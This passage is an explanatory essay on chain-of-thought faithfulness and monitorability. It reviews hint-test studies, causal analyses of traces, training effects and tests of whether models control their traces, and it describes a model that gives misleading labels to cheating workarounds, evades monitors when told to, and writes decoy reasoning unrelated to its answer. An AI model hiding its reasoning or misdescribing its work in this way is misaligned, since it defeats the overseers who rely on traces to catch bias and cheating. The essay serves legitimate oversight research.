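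How easy a task is depends on the model. The probe could generally detect the answer earlier in larger versions of R1 than in smaller ones. If the student submits a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes, a strong model probably recognises it at once, and its line-by-line check may be mostly for show. Its trace is likely to be better evidence if her proof is new and difficult.

### The hint test

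Another approach is to influence a model's answer deliberately and see whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. A typical version works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers C.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep the question only if the model now answers B.
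4. Check whether the new trace mentions the hint as a reason for the answer.

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 50 questions and acknowledges the hint in 20 of those traces, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. In a study Anthropic published in April 2025, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 open models, including Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone, the type most like the student's hopeful message.

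A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement when they answer. They may instead leave it out because answers are shorter. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually miss it.

Faithfulness rates depend too much on the scoring method to show whether traces have become more faithful since 2025. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same traces in three ways and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one method and seventh under another. The hint also affects the rates. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a prompt expresses a preference. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged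 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

If the trace doesn't mention the student's remark that she is fairly sure of the proof, what she should infer depends on how often traces acknowledge a real influence. Suppose she starts at even odds that the remark influenced the verdict, and that traces never cite such a remark when it had no influence. If traces acknowledge a real influence 25% of the time, the omission lowers the probability only to 43%. If they acknowledge it 89.9% of the time, the probability falls to 9%. She should be similarly cautious about a trace that never mentions being in a test, since Claude Opus 4.6's activations sometimes showed signs that it recognised a test when its output didn't.

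### Is it unfaithful to leave out the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one, since a trace can omit something without saying anything false. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of activations, so any account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave most of it out. Grice's maxim of quantity is another reason to expect omissions, because a cooperative writer doesn't repeat what the reader already knows. The user has just mentioned the professor's opinion, so such a writer would have no need to repeat it.

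Suppose a mathematician hears from a professor that a theorem is true, then finds a proof and writes it down. She can honestly leave the professor out of it. But if a journal had asked her whether the theorem was true, and she had endorsed it mainly because of the professor, an argument that left him out would mislead the editor into thinking she had checked it independently. The student is in the editor's position, because she needs to know whether the model's verdict depends on her own opinion.

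Zaman and Srivastava also have experimental evidence that an incomplete trace can still be part of the computation. In their main tests on small models, at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test. When they replaced the whole text of each failed trace with three dots, the model's answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so those traces had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

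They then separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect it had by changing the trace:

direct effect = P(B | hint, original trace) − P(B | no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = P(B | no hint, hinted trace) − P(B | no hint, original trace)

Suppose a hint points to answer B, and the model writes an original trace without the hint and a hinted trace with it. Given the original trace and no hint, the model assigns B a probability of 10%. Adding only the hint raises this to 25%, so the direct effect is 15 percentage points. Swapping in only the hinted trace raises it from 10% to 40%, so the indirect effect is 30 points.

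When the hint was the professor's opinion, the small models showed a clear indirect effect on all the tasks. A trace written with that opinion in the prompt pushed the model towards B even after the opinion was removed. Such a trace contains some of the model's reasons for answering B, but it doesn't show why the reasoning took that direction. Results varied with the model and the hint. When the hint was in the question's metadata, the hinted traces of Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, made the hinted answer less likely.

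Their other main argument is weaker. When they sampled 16 traces per question from one model given the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90%. They take this as a sign that single traces are often just incomplete, but the student normally sees only one. A model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its traces would also reach 89% with 16 attempts. And when the judge that looked for mentions reported one, it was right only 36% of the time, so false reports would accumulate over repeated attempts.

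### A needed trace can still omit an influence

One explanation for failures on the hint test is that most of the questions were too easy. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model which doesn't need its trace can use it to rationalise an answer it already has, whereas a trace that the model needs will reveal what a monitor is looking for. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that this is too simple, because a model may need its trace for one part of a task and not for another. They distinguish four levels, which we can illustrate with a model that diagnoses patients and takes their age into account:

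- Level 0: the model may be able to reach the diagnosis without a trace.
- Level 1: it needs the trace to reach the diagnosis, perhaps to convert laboratory results into familiar units, but it can allow for age in a single step at the end.
- Level 2: it can't allow for age separately from the trace, for instance because age slightly biases many of the written steps.
- Level 3: it needs several consecutive steps devoted mainly to age.

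To test Level 1, the researchers used problems on which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace. They then compared how often it was right with and without some fact about the patient:

minimum share of right answers influenced = (rate with the fact − rate without it) ÷ rate with the fact

If a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, sex influenced at least 20% of the right answers it gave when it knew. On a difficult diagnosis task, the measured figures were at least 19% for sex and 24% for another clinical attribute, yet the traces almost never cited either as an influence. The method gives a rate across many traces but can't identify which ones left something out.

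Bürger and colleagues assume that a good trace should mention any fact with more than a tiny effect on the answer. One could object, as with the hint test, that a doctor might also allow for a patient's sex without writing it down. Whether a trace should mention such a fact depends on who is reading it, and an auditor checking for sex bias would certainly want to know if the patient's sex affected the answer.

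The study tested fairly small open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families and found omissions at Levels 0 to 2. The researchers expect traces to become reliable at Level 3 if the influence takes enough steps to process. They think the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, in which monitors caught nearly everything, were probably at Level 3.

The student's hopeful tone may well be a Level 1 influence. A model could need two pages of algebra to check her proof, do all of it correctly, and still be swayed by her tone in a close judgement at the end. The algebra would be good evidence of how the model checked the steps, but it wouldn't show why the model accepted a doubtful one.

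### How training changes traces

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. Boppana and colleagues use Grice's maxims to explain how this affects the written reasoning. Training discourages irrelevant or unsupported steps because they tend to lead to wrong answers. But it does little to enforce the maxims of quantity and manner, because reasoning can be far too long or very hard to follow and still lead to the right answer.

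It also does little to keep the vocabulary normal. If a model came to write "harbour" to mean "a case I have already ruled out", its answers would be no worse, but anyone reading the trace would be unable to follow it. The traces in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) haven't drifted nearly that far from normal usage, though some are oddly clipped. One by GPT-5.5 begins "We need answer multiple choice", and one by GPT-5.6 Sol reduces a physics problem to a single line of symbols.

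A familiar word used in a misleading sense may be harder to notice than a strange one. On coding tasks that couldn't be done honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround openly as bypassing a constraint, while GPT-6 Astra often described the same kind of workaround as modularisation, the ordinary practice of dividing code into parts. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment, but a reader who took the word in its usual sense would still miss the cheating.

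If developers reward or penalise a model for the content of its written reasoning, the model may learn to write what they prefer regardless of what it is computing, so the reasoning becomes weaker evidence.

### Can models control their traces?

A trace would also be poor evidence if a model could write anything there and still reach the right answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a test of this on 13 models. The researchers gave each model problems with an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The models followed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often continued to break the instruction after writing in the trace that they were breaking it.

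*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a summary by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) of their own study, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning traces 2.7% of the time and similar instructions about its final answers 61.9% of the time. The models understood the instructions and could follow similar ones outside their traces. They had less control over a trace when they reasoned for longer or needed the trace to get the answer right.

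This was reassuring, because a model that can't avoid the word "chromosome" in its trace probably can't write a convincing false account of its reasoning. But following a user's odd instruction is only a stand-in for hiding something, and OpenAI acknowledged it didn't know why models had so little control over their traces or whether that would change.

### GPT-6 Astra

This had changed by 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what a model did, and the main concern here was what a monitor could learn from the trace. Astra was also much better at following instructions about its traces. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. These figures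 aren't directly comparable with the range from March, because they cover only question-answering tasks and traces of similar length.

In one example, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about something else. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the answer in their written reasoning anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so its written reasoning was neither a step in finding the answer nor a report of how it found it.

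Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was instructed to do so, and the company says Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But Astra's reasoning traces were also less informative to monitors in tests without that instruction. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them almost empty, and the gap narrowed when its traces were longer.

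But on health questions where the user gave an opinion, a gap remained even in long traces. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the trace gave what looked like an independent reason, which is almost exactly the student's problem. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a user might have learned more from the answer than from the reasoning behind it. In Young's tests of open models, by contrast, the traces were much more revealing than the answers.

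Astra may need its traces less. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in writing, it could do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This ability can be hard to measure. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, found that some tended to reason in writing even when told not to. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its traces had risen along with its ability to do without them, but is still investigating the cause. If the two are connected, then on some questions that an older model had to reason through in writing, a newer model's trace may be merely a report.

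A change in design could have the same effect. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a token. OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's architecture doesn't explain the increase in control. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning where nobody could read it.
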